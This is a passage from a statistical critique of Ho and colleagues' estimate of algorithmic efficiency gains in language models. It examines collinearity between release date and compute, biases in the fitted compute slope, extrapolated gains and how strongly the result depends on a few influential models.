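The check on irreducible loss offers only limited reassurance. When Ho and colleagues added this term to model 7, the doubling time was 5.4 months, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 10.8 months; the same check in the preprint gave 8.8 months. Adding the term changed the doubling time only slightly, and in opposite directions in the two versions. But the fitted irreducible loss was zero or below for both WikiText benchmarks and only 0.21 nats for Penn Treebank, so the new formula was hardly different from the old one. Fixing the term at several plausible positive values and refitting would have been a more demanding test.

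### Did the pace change?

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace changed by letting model 7 have different rates before and after the start of a chosen year. They repeated the fit with cutoffs from 2016 to 2020.

For every cutoff, the median doubling time was shorter in the later period, which would mean that progress had sped up. The difference was usually small, but it was very pronounced for the 2017 cutoff. There are good reasons not to attribute this to the transformer, which appeared that year. Few models in the dataset date from before 2017, so the earlier rate in that comparison is very uncertain. A real and lasting acceleration should also show up clearly when the cutoff moves to 2016 or 2018, because most of the models stay on the same side of it, but those differences were much smaller. With five cutoffs to try, one large difference could easily arise by chance.

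The test is too weak to rule out a modest change in either direction, and it contains no information about the years after 2023.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Extending the study's trend over nine years, with efficiency doubling every 7.5 months, gives 14.4 doublings, or a gain of about 22,000 times. Taken literally, this means that to reach the same loss in 2023, a developer using 2014 methods would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute as one using 2023 methods.

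Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues state that their dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold one. They explain that observing such a saving would require an early model trained with enormous compute and a recent model that matched it with very little, and early researchers did not train models on that scale. The missing example is therefore not evidence against the trend, but it does mean that the total comes entirely from the formula.

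Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. At the slow end of the pooled 90% interval, a doubling time of 22.5 months gives a 28-fold gain over nine years. At the fast end, a doubling time of 1.7 months gives a gain of about 10¹⁹ times, which is not credible. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the very short doubling times. The 22,000-fold figure is best read as a restatement of the central estimate, with no independent support.

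Ho and colleagues also caution that some innovations may help much more at large scale than at small scale. Through experiments and a survey of other research, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain at small amounts of compute. The extrapolation therefore does not imply that modern methods would let a tiny model match a much larger old one, and Ho and colleagues say their work provides no compelling evidence that this is possible.

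### How much came from scaling?

Language models improved because developers used far more compute and used it more efficiently. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training compute had doubled about every six months, and they estimate that it had grown around a million-fold since 2014. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold efficiency gain gives an increase in effective compute of about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute contributed 6 of those 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%. The million is rounded up generously, since nine years of six-month doublings gives growth of about 260,000-fold, but using the smaller figure lowers the share only to 56%.

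This calculation divides up effective compute. To divide up the improvement in performance itself, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each factor with its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The averaging is necessary because each factor's effect depends on which others have already been added. Suppose scaling alone would lower perplexity from 100 to 50, better methods alone would lower it to 80, and both together would lower it to 40. Scaling contributes 50 points if it is added first and 40 if second, for an average of 45. Better methods contribute 20 points if added first and 10 if second, for an average of 15. Scaling therefore receives 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the credit.

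The main study applied the method to pairs of well-known models, using the perplexities that model 7 predicts. Some of the results are below. An LSTM is a widely used kind of recurrent network, and GPT-2 is a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Pair of models | Larger models and datasets | Efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 79% | 22% |
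| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 86% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues summarise the full set as showing that 60% to 95% of performance gains came from scaling and 5% to 40% from algorithms, although the lowest scaling share in their revised table is 57%. They count better data as part of algorithms.

The share from efficiency is smaller for the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that spending on compute rose faster than methods improved, especially after GPT-2. They consider a slowdown in innovation less likely because the test with yearly cutoffs found none after 2018, but that test is too weak to give this view much support. The share also depends on which models are paired. Only about a year separates the 2018 transformer from GPT-2, so the formula allows little time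 for efficiency to improve, while GPT-2 was much larger and was trained on much more text.

The percentages come from model 7's central estimates and have no uncertainty intervals. Ho and colleagues present them as illustrative only. The rate of progress is so uncertain that the true shares could differ substantially. The split between parameters and data is even less reliable, because Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from data to parameters.

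## Can the regression separate release date from training compute?

Newer language models have usually had both better methods and more training compute than older ones, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to performance. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. A regression can separate the two only by using models that were unusually large or small for their release date.

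### A simplified model

A formula with fewer terms than model 7 makes the problem easier to see. Suppose loss depends only on total training compute, C, and release date, t, measured in years:

ln L = a − b ln C − c t

Here b is the compute slope, the scaling exponent for compute, and c is the yearly fall in log loss, ln L, at fixed compute. Matching a year's reduction through compute alone would require raising ln C by c/b, so efficiency grows at a continuous rate of c/b per year.

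Now suppose typical training compute grows at a constant rate g, and let u be the amount by which a particular model's ln C lies above or below that trend. Then ln C = ln C₀ + g t + u, and the formula becomes

ln L = constant − (b g + c) t − b u

The total trend, s = b g + c, is the rate at which loss falls for models that stay on the compute trend. Published losses and dates determine s fairly well. But b appears separately only in the last term. If every model lay exactly on the trend, u would always be zero, and every value of b would fit equally well as long as c equalled s − b g. The rate of efficiency growth is

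c/b = s/b − g

so an error in b passes directly into the answer.

Statisticians call a strong correlation between explanatory variables collinearity, and they measure its effect with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between ln C and t. This factor is how many times larger the variance of the estimates of b and c is than it would be if dates and compute had the same spread but were uncorrelated. It is 1.3 when r is 0.5, 5.3 when r is 0.9, and 50 when r is 0.99. With a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would need about five times as many models to estimate b as precisely as with uncorrelated data.

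Ho and colleagues mention the correlation between release date and training compute in their dataset without giving its size, but a rough guess is possible. About 80% of their models with known compute lie within a 25,000-fold range, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 in ln C if ln C is roughly normally distributed. If release dates have a standard deviation of two years and compute grew fourfold a year, the correlation is about 0.7 and the variance inflation factor is about 2. The factor would be much higher in a dataset of only the largest models from each year.

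If this guess is roughly right, the dataset contains many models off the compute trend, and collinearity between date and total compute cannot alone explain the wide intervals. Two other problems matter at least as much. The formula for efficiency growth turns a modest error in b into a large error in the rate, and models can lie off the trend for reasons that bias the estimate of b.

### How the slope determines the rate

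Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that loss falls by about 10% a year in total (s = 0.10) and compute grows fourfold a year (g = ln 4, or 1.39), which matches the six-month doubling that Ho and colleagues cite for physical compute.

| Compute slope b | Fall in loss from doubling compute | Yearly fall at fixed compute, c | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 0.058 | 7.0 times | 4.3 months |
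| 0.04 | 2.7% | 0.045 | 3.0 times | 7.5 months |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 0.031 | 1.8 times | 13.6 months |
| 0.06 | 4.1% | 0.017 | 1.3 times | 29.7 months |

All four rows fit models on the trend equally well. The slope doubles from the first row to the last, but the doubling time becomes seven times as long. With a slope above 0.072, growth in compute would explain more than the whole improvement, and the formula would imply that methods had become less efficient.

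A shallower compute slope b raises the estimated growth rate in two ways. The regression attributes more of the fall in loss to release date, which makes c larger. Each unit of that improvement is also equivalent to more compute, because a given increase in compute lowers the estimated loss by less. At a slope of 0.05, lowering b by 10% raises the estimated growth rate by 36%.

### Intervals for a ratio

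The doubling time has the slope b in its denominator, so a symmetric interval for b gives an asymmetric one for the doubling time. If b is 0.05 plus or minus 0.01, the table gives a central doubling time of 13.6 months and a range of 7.5 to 29.7, which extends 16 months above the centre but only 6 below it.

If b could instead be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.075, the growth rate would range from 2.61 to −0.05 per year. Because this range includes zero, the corresponding doubling times fall into two separate ranges, one of 3.2 months or more and the other of −157 months or less.

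Fieller's theorem gives a confidence interval for the rate of efficiency growth without dividing one estimate by another. If R is the true rate, c − R b must equal zero, so the 95% confidence interval contains every R for which the estimate of c − R b is within about two standard errors of zero. The standard error depends on R, so the interval is usually lopsided. If b is not significantly different from zero, the interval for the growth rate has no finite limit on at least one side. The doubling time has c in its denominator, so its interval becomes unbounded when c is not significantly different from zero.

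A bootstrap has the same problem if researchers sort the resampled doubling times and read off percentiles. A resample in which efficiency fell very slowly might give a doubling time of −157 months. Sorting puts it at the same end as the resamples with the fastest progress, although it belongs with the slowest. Ho and colleagues used this method in their preprint and got a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months for non-transformer models, around a central estimate of 8.8 months.

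### The two year coefficients

Model 7 has a second identification problem because it has two coefficients for year. If the two penalties make up similar shares of the loss in most language models, the regression will fit almost equally well with slightly faster progress in one penalty and slightly slower progress in the other.

The sum of α_year and β_year was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples (95.2% in the preprint). Ho and colleagues find a statistically significant gain in effective compute even though neither coefficient is significant alone, which they explain by the negative correlation between the two. Epoch AI likewise reports that the result for compute seemed much more stable than the split between parameters and data.

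The 94.9% figure is the share of resamples in which α_year + β_year is positive, but that sum can differ in sign from efficiency growth. Effective compute grows at a rate of α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data, and the two divisors are very different. For example, if a resample had α_year = −0.05 and β_year = 0.04, with the published exponents α_param = 0.083 and β_data = 0.030, the sum would be −0.01, but effective compute would grow at a rate of 0.73 per year, doubling every 11 months. The share of resamples with positive efficiency growth could therefore be higher or lower than 94.9%.

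The estimated total changes little when progress moves from the parameter term to the data term, but this stability does not show whether the regression can separate release date from training compute. The total would look just as stable if every resample shared the same bias in the scaling exponents.

### Using total compute alone

Ho and colleagues fit a compute-only specification, which is close to the simplified model. It gave doubling times of one to five months, and they left it out of their pooled estimate.

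The fitted compute slope in this specification is 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012. At a slope of 0.004, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by less than 3%. No controlled experiment on language models supports such a weak effect. The very short doubling times follow directly from this small slope.

Ho and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the small slope. If both Chinchilla exponents equal α and developers increase N and D together, loss falls in proportion to (ND)^(−α/2), so the exponent on ND is half of α. But this halving doesn't fully explain the small slope. Model 7's own exponents imply a compute slope of about 0.022, more than five times the fitted value.

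Uneven allocation probably explains much of the rest, because a badly proportioned model benefits less from its compute than a well-proportioned one. This makes total compute a noisy measure of useful compute, and noise in an explanatory variable flattens its estimated slope.

The specification's cross-validation error changed greatly between the two versions of the study:

| Lowest mean squared error | Preprint | Published version |
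|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Compute-only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |
| No date terms (model 16) | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| No date terms, separate exponents for transformers (model 17) | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |

The preprint's error of 0.72 looks more like the result of a failed fit than of a bad formula. Ho and colleagues report that model 7 accounts for about 91% of the variation in held-out losses, which implies a total variance of a little over 0.5. Guessing the average loss for every model would therefore give a smaller error than the preprint's.

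A formula with an absurd compute slope and a doubling time of a few months predicts losses nearly as well as the preferred one. Accurate predictions are therefore only weak evidence that a regression has correctly divided the improvement between release date and training compute.

### Is the fitted slope plausible?

Ho and colleagues write that model 7's exponents imply that loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), a compute slope of 0.05. This would agree well with the 0.048 that they quote from Kaplan and colleagues. But the published exponents do not give 0.05. Under the best allocation, the compute slope is

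α_param β_data/(α_param + β_data) = (0.083 × 0.030)/(0.083 + 0.030) = 0.022

The preprint's exponents give 0.025. The paper's figure may come from the simple average of the two exponents, 0.057, which describes how loss responds when N and D grow by the same factor. Compute grows by the square of that factor, so the slope with respect to compute must be about half as large.

The paper also contrasts its slope with a value of about 0.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues. This exaggerates the gap, because 0.3 is an exponent for parameters or data and applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible level. A fairer comparison uses total loss and total compute. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the lowest loss achievable under the Chinchilla law falls from about 3.8 nats at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2.1 nats at 10²² FLOP. The average slope over this range, which covers most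 of the dataset, is about 0.056.

The regression's slope is thus about 40% of what controlled experiments suggest. Putting model 7's published coefficients into the simplified formula gives a rough estimate of how this affects the doubling time. Ho and colleagues do not report this calculation. Their fit implies that a year of progress lowers ln L by 0.028. With fourfold yearly growth in compute, the total trend s is 0.058. If s is held fixed, a slope of 0.022 gives the original doubling time of 6.6 months, and a slope of 0.03 gives 15 months. A slope above 0.042 would mean that efficiency had fallen.

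Falling efficiency is not believable, so if the true slope is near 0.05, at least one other input must be wrong. The assumed compute growth is a likely candidate because many models in the dataset came from academic groups, whose budgets may have grown more slowly than those of leading companies. If their compute only doubled each year, s would be 0.043, and a slope of 0.05 would give a doubling time of about 50 months. The experimental slope also may not transfer exactly, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer. These uncertainties make it unwise to replace the published estimate with a corrected number, but a steeper slope would lengthen the doubling time under either assumption about compute growth.

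### Errors in recorded compute

Random errors in recorded compute make the regression underestimate the slope on compute and attribute too much of the improvement to release date. Some models that appear to have used a lot of compute for their date are ordinary models whose compute was overstated. Their losses are no lower than usual, so extra compute looks less useful than it is.

Collinearity makes this worse, because the date already accounts for the trend in compute. Only the deviations from the trend help to estimate b, and errors make up a larger share of the deviations than of the total. The fitted slope is approximately

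b × Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(error))

Suppose the errors in ln C have a variance equal to 5% of the total variance of ln C. If compute were unrelated to date, these errors would lower the estimated slope by about 5%. If the correlation between ln C and date is 0.9, the deviations of ln C from its trend over time contain only 19% of the variance, so the same errors lower the slope by 21%. In the earlier example, a true slope of 0.05 would appear as 0.040, and the estimated doubling time would fall from 13.6 months to 7.3.

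The language dataset probably contains such errors, because Ho and colleagues had to reconstruct some parameter counts and left repeated passes out of model 7. If some models were trained for hundreds of passes over their data and others for one, 6ND can misstate the compute of individual models by a factor of hundreds.

Errors in compute that change steadily with date leave b unchanged but bias g. If older models were trained with more passes over their text, ignoring the repeated passes understates the compute of old models most and makes compute appear to grow faster than it did. This overstates g and so lowers the estimated rate of efficiency growth. The net effect of ignoring repeated passes therefore depends on how much of the variation in passes follows a trend and how much is specific to individual papers.

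### When better methods change the budget

Whitfill describes a bias that can occur even if every compute figure is correct, because developers choose the size of a run partly according to how good their methods are. Whitfill derives its direction using a version of the augmented law with only the data term. If developers with better methods than others at the same date choose larger datasets, the regression overestimates the exponent and underestimates the rate of progress. If they choose smaller datasets, both errors reverse.

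In the simplified model, a small amount of selection can substantially change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the true slope is 0.05 and the true doubling time is 13.6 months. If developers that use ten times the normal compute for their date also have methods 1.6 times as efficient as normal, the regression would give a slope of about 0.06 and a doubling time of 30 months. If those developers were instead less efficient by the same factor, it would give a slope of about 0.04 and a doubling time of 7.5 months.

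Whitfill gives plausible arguments that the estimated rate could be too low or too high. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the strongest engineering teams, which would make the estimate too low. But a company with much better methods might have little reason to scale further if it can release the leading model without a very large dataset. That would make the estimate too high.

To gauge the size of the effect, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues but invented the losses. The true rate of progress was set at 0.45 per year, a doubling time of about 18 months. The regression estimated 0.165 per year (50 months) when the correlation between hidden efficiency and dataset size was 0.5, and 0.93 per year (9 months) when it was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on Whitfill's assumption about how much efficiency varies between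 developers, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

Whitfill also compares the data exponent of about 0.37 from controlled experiments with the 0.04 in the preprint by Ho and colleagues. As a rough first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the preprint may have overstated progress about ninefold. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the 2024 study's researchers calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

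The ninefold figure is less certain than the general objection. The gap between experiment and regression is closer to 2.5-fold when measured on total loss and total compute. On the other hand, Whitfill's calculation changes the exponent but not the year coefficient. Correcting the exponent would normally lower the year coefficient too, because the two together must still match the total trend. The rate would then fall by more than the exponent rose. As Whitfill acknowledges, the exponents could also differ for many reasons other than selection.

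Growth in compute may also cause efficiency to grow, because researchers need compute to discover better methods, and no regression of this kind can remove that link. One commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the vision study on the forum LessWrong, argues that such estimates therefore cannot predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Another replies that researchers test most ideas in many small runs, so a limit on large runs alone would slow progress little. Even perfectly separating date from compute would not settle this dispute, because the date coefficient combines everything that improved methods over time, including the compute that researchers spent on experiments.

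### Fixing the slope from outside

The most direct remedy is to estimate b from models trained with the same methods and use that value in s/b − g. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for a different measure of performance, the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a software task that the agent completes half the time. The paper compares time horizon with training compute within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

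Their formula has the same structure as the simplified model. The growth rate of the time horizon equals the compute slope multiplied by the sum of compute growth and efficiency growth. Using the slope from the two families, they estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months. This is close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues, although time horizons also reflect post-training.

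The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only 30 data points from two model families, and the gains from compute level off somewhat among the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their size. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, a single shared slope explained 95% of the remaining variation instead of 91%. Epoch AI still lists their result with a 95% interval of a factor of 2 to 40 per year. Taking b from outside the regression removes the collinearity, but errors in s, g and the borrowed slope remain.

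Choosing a slope to borrow is harder for the perplexity dataset, because the Chinchilla exponents come from dense transformers and may not suit the recurrent networks in the dataset. A researcher would need separate slopes for each architecture and an irreducible loss for each test text, and the published perplexities do not determine either well.

A prior is a less strict version of the same remedy. Suppose the data alone give a slope of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, and earlier experiments suggest 0.05 with the same standard error. Combining them gives 0.04 with a standard error of 0.007. In the illustrative table, this raises the doubling time from 4.3 to 7.5 months. Half the information about the slope comes from the prior, so researchers who use one should show how the result changes with different priors. The regularization in Ho and colleagues' fits is a poor substitute because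 it shrinks coefficients whether or not small values are realistic.

### Better comparisons within the data

Another approach is to give each developer its own constant, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) does in a regression on more recent models. The regression then compares each developer's models mainly with one another, so a developer that is always more efficient than its rivals no longer biases the slope. The slope can still be biased if a developer improves its methods and raises its budget at the same time. Developer constants can also make collinearity worse, since many developers release few models and make each one larger than the last. Because the constants leave less variation to estimate from, errors in recorded compute distort the estimates more.

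Researchers can similarly give each release year its own constant, so that b depends only on differences between models from the same year. This removes the assumption of steady progress, but large and small models from the same year often come from different developers who use different methods. Comparing models within the same family avoids most of that problem.

Whitfill suggests two stronger designs. In an experiment, researchers can assign compute or methods at random, which breaks the link between them. With published models, they could look for an instrument, something that changes developers' compute budgets but has no other connection with the quality of their methods. A sudden chip shortage could serve as one only if it didn't also push developers to work harder on efficiency.

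More models trained with unusual amounts of compute and data for their year would also help. One of the vision study's researchers says in the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that such models would have improved the analysis substantially. Training them specially for the regression could bias it, though, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, and developers have little reason to optimise them for small budgets. A small model built with current techniques may therefore understate what current researchers could achieve with little compute, which would make scale look more important than it is. Published models far from the trend also provide much of the information about b, so errors in the records for those few models can change the estimate substantially.

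## How much does the estimate depend on a few models?

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to roughly 200 models, but their estimate of the rate of progress could depend mostly on a handful of them. Statisticians developed measures of this kind of dependence in the late 1970s, and those measures show which kinds of model to check.

### Leverage, Cook's distance and DFBETAS

An observation's leverage is the amount by which the regression's prediction for it changes when its own outcome changes by one unit. If a model has a leverage of 0.3, raising its recorded loss by 0.1 nats raises the fitted loss at that point by 0.03. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, calculate leverage from the explanatory variables alone. If the matrix X has a row for each observation and a column for each coefficient, the leverages are the diagonal entries of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. They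 lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, the number of coefficients, so with n observations the average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any observation above 2p/n. Model 7 has ten coefficients, so with 200 language models the average would be 0.05 and the threshold 0.1. (Because model 7 is nonlinear, the derivatives of its predictions take the place of the columns of X.)

Their main example has two correlated predictors, as in the problem with date and compute. They predict the strength of ten wooden beams from density and moisture content, and denser beams tend to be drier. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.60, because it is both light and dry, although neither value is extreme on its own. Without it, the effects of density and moisture would be much harder to separate. Removing it moves every coefficient by about one standard error, but a search for badly predicted observations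 would have missed it because its residual (the gap between its actual and predicted strength) is unremarkable.

High leverage gives an observation the power to move a fit, but whether it does so also depends on its outcome. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the two in what is now known as Cook's distance:

D = (r²/p) × h/(1 − h)

Here h is the leverage and r is the residual divided by its standard error. D measures how far the whole set of coefficients moves when a researcher deletes the observation. Cook converts D to a confidence level. A level of 50%, for example, means that the deletion moves the estimates to the edge of their 50% confidence region. Cook would like every deletion to leave the estimates well inside the 10% region. In American economic data for 1947 to 1962, the largest r was for 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the estimates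 most, to the edge of the 35% region.

The usual measure of a model's influence on a single coefficient is DFBETAS, which is the change in the coefficient when that model is deleted, divided by the coefficient's standard error. The University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* gives a common threshold of 2/√n, which is 0.14 for 200 models. The doubling time is a ratio of several coefficients, so a small DFBETAS for each does not guarantee a small change in the doubling time. Refitting the formula without the model and recording the new doubling time is safer.

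### What a model adds to the date coefficient

In 1933 the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published a result that explains which models matter. Take the simplified formula, ln L = a − b ln C − c t. A researcher can estimate c in two steps. The first is to predict each model's date from its compute with an ordinary regression and keep the part left over, d. The second is to calculate

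c = −Σ(d × ln L)/Σd²

This gives exactly the same c as fitting the whole formula at once. A model released on exactly the date its compute predicts has d = 0, so its loss has no direct effect on c, however accurately its developers measured it. Late models with little compute have large positive values of d, and early models with a lot of compute have large negative ones. The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* recommend the added-variable plot, which is based on the same idea, for finding the observations that most affect a particular coefficient.

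In a hypothetical set of six models, the first five appear in years 0 to 4 and lie exactly on the trend ln C = 1.4t, so compute C grows about fourfold a year. The sixth appears in year 5 with only as much compute as the model from year 1.

| Year | ln C | Date left over after prediction from compute, d (years) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.23 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.92 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.62 | 0.2 |
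| 3 | 4.2 | −0.31 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.08 | 1.0 |

The sixth model accounts for 77% of Σd², but c cannot be estimated without it, because compute perfectly predicts the dates of the other five models and every d is then zero.

Suppose log loss falls by 0.10 a year along the trend, and the sixth model's loss implies b = 0.04 and c = 0.044. Efficiency then grows at c/b = 1.1 per year and doubles every 7.6 months. If the sixth model's log loss were 0.02 lower, b would fall to 0.036, c would rise to 0.049, and the doubling time would be 6.2 months. If its log loss were 0.02 higher, the doubling time would be 9.3 months. At a loss of 3 nats, changing log loss by 0.02 changes perplexity by about 6%, and preparing the test text differently could easily have that effect.

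The usual diagnostics don't reveal how much the estimate depends on the sixth model. That model has a leverage of 1, so the fitted formula passes exactly through it whatever its loss. Its Cook's distance is undefined, which Cook warns will happen when the remaining data cannot determine the coefficients. The leverage threshold of 2p/n equals 1, which no leverage can exceed. The variance inflation factor is only 1.4, which suggests that collinearity is mild, but it is that low only because of a single model.

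A second model with the same date and compute as the sixth would help, but it would also make the estimate's dependence on the pair harder to see. Each of the two would have a leverage of 0.5, which is lower than that of the models from years 0 and 4. Course notes from Dalhousie University call this masking, which occurs because r observations with identical explanatory variables can each have a leverage of at most 1/r. If one of the pair had a log loss 0.02 above the original value and the other 0.02 below, the doubling time would still be 7.6 months. Deleting one of them would change it to 6.2 or 9.3 months, and deleting both would make it impossible to estimate.

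Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, describe data in which one distant point almost wholly determines the slope, so a large sample is effectively two data points. They note that such a point may be an error or the most valuable observation in the study. The sixth model is valuable because nothing else in the data separates date from compute. Deleting it would be a mistake, but its loss, date and compute all need careful checking.

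### Which language models are likely to matter?

Ho and colleagues publish no leverages or Cook's distances, and they do not report how the doubling time changes when they remove individual models. The Frisch–Waugh result can still help identify models that might have high leverage. Because model 7 has a separate constant for each test text, such a model must be unusual for its date among models scored on the same text.

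Small late models are probably the larger group. By 2022, leading companies were training on very large amounts of text, but academic groups were still testing new designs on modest budgets. The dataset includes several of these academic models, including Infinity-former, B2T Connection and a transformer with decaying fast weights. Researchers usually publish a small model because its new method works well, so these models may be better than a typical small model of the same date. That would make progress look faster. Progress would also look faster if a model's low loss came partly from repeated passes over the training text, because model 7 does not count those passes.

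The dataset has few large early models and few of any size from before 2017, so a model from those years with an unusually large size or training set could have high leverage. Among later models, GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, a large transformer that Nvidia released in 2019, are likely candidates for high leverage. GPT-2 is a particular concern because OpenAI left Wikipedia out of its training text, which probably raised its loss on the WikiText benchmarks. Overstating a large early model's loss makes compute look less useful and progress look faster.

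### Models from the same paper

A single paper can also have too much influence by contributing many similar models. Ho and colleagues originally collected 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. The main fit uses at most three models per paper, which limits this influence but also discards useful comparisons between models with the same date and different sizes.

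As an alternative, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper. It was about 0.45, which they describe as not very strong. It still matters, because the average of n errors with equal correlations of ρ is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 14 OPT models therefore count as about two independent models, and three of them count as 1.6. The correlation makes comparisons within a paper more precise, because shared errors cancel out.

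This version gave a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9. Ho and colleagues call this consistent with model 7's 6.1 months, and the intervals do overlap, but the yearly gain rises from 3.9-fold to 6.3-fold. The fitted coefficients are hard to believe. They imply that effective data grew 20-fold a year while effective parameters shrank by about a third, and together they give a doubling time of 3.2 months. When Ho and colleagues ran the same check in their preprint, they got 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8, and attributed about 40% of the progress to parameters. The treatment of related models, which seemed to make little difference before the data review, makes a noticeable difference after it.

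### Matching a few models directly

The estimate depends most on a few models when it comes from comparing models of equal performance. Ho and colleagues did this to check the regression. They chose a reference model, found later models with similar losses, and fitted a line to the fall in training compute over time.

| Reference model | Version | Losses treated as similar (nats) | Halving time (months) |
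|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Preprint | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | Preprint | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 |
| Gopher | Preprint | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 |
| Megatron-LM | NeurIPS | 2.87 to 3.06 | 11.7 |
| ALiBi | NeurIPS | unclear | 16.6 |

The preprint's results for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 differ by a factor of 2.5. Their ranges of loss overlap and the level of performance is nearly the same, so the choice of models probably explains much of the difference. In the later version, the chart for Megatron-LM names only seven models, and the chart for ALiBi, a transformer with a simplified way of tracking word order, names six. Three models appear in both charts, so the two results are not independent. With so few points, the earliest and latest models have high leverage, like those from years 0 and 4 in the example above.

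The matches are also loose. With a compute slope of 0.05, going from the top to the bottom of the Megatron-LM range would take 3.6 times as much compute, and the Gopher range would take about 75 times as much. The paper gives the ALiBi range as 1.18 to 1.34, which cannot be in nats because the shared models have losses of about 3. The numbers would fit if they were base-10 logarithms of perplexity, which would make the range 2.72 to 3.09 nats.

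Ho and colleagues note that 11.7 and 16.6 months both lie within their pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, but that interval is wide enough to include most plausible answers. Both results are above 11.3 months, the upper end of model 7's own 90% interval. This is some evidence that model 7 overestimates the rate of progress, but Ho and colleagues are right not to rely on it, because the results depend so much on the reference model.

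### What cross-validation and the bootstrap can show

When Ho and colleagues compared specifications by cross-validation, they left out each model in turn and recorded only how well a fit to the remaining models predicted the missing loss. These prediction errors don't measure each model's influence on the doubling time, because leaving out a model can change the doubling time a great deal with little effect on predictions. Recording the doubling time from each fit would have provided an influence analysis with almost no extra computation.

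The cross-validation scores may depend on a few models. With 200 models, one prediction that misses by 0.5 nats adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error, which is more than the gap between model 7 and the version with progress in parameters only.

One published score suggests that this sensitivity is real. Model 11, which lets every coefficient differ by test text, had an error of 0.144 without regularization and 0.046 with the weakest penalty. If one bad prediction caused the whole difference, that prediction was off by more than 4 nats. The fitting program may have failed, or some coefficients may have depended on so few language models that they could not be determined after one of those models was deleted.

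The bootstrap reflects the influence of individual models, because each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting any given model. If the doubling time depends heavily on one model, the resamples with and without it will give different results and the interval will widen. In the six-model example, a third of resamples would omit the sixth model and give no estimate. The interval doesn't show which model is responsible, but a researcher could find it by comparing the resamples that include each model with those that don't.

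The influence of a group of models is harder to test with a bootstrap, because a resample is less likely to omit the whole group. The chance of omitting a particular pair is about 14%, but for a particular group of five it is 0.7%, and for ten it is about 1 in 20,000. A bootstrap with 100 resamples will therefore almost never show how the estimate changes without ten specific models. It also can't correct a wrong entry in the data, because every resample that includes that model repeats the error.

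### How many models would overturn the result?

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) examines how much a result could change if someone removed the small fraction of the data that influences it most. Testing every possible group is impractical, because there are about 65 million ways to choose four models from 200, and refitting the regression for each would take about two years at one second per fit.

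Their method avoids this by giving every observation a weight of 1 and calculating how quickly the result changes as each weight falls. Adding up the largest effects in one direction approximates the largest change that removing a group of any given size could cause. The researcher then refits the formula once without that group. The actual change is a lower bound on the result's sensitivity, even if the approximation missed a worse group.

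Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known economic studies. A study of small loans in Mexico had about 16,500 observations, and removing a single one changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results held when they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

Standard errors don't measure how much an estimate depends on a few observations. They shrink as a dataset grows, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% of observations does not, because 1% of a larger dataset contains more observations. This sensitivity depends on how large the result is compared with the noise in the data, and an estimate can be sensitive even when the formula is correct and there are no gross outliers.

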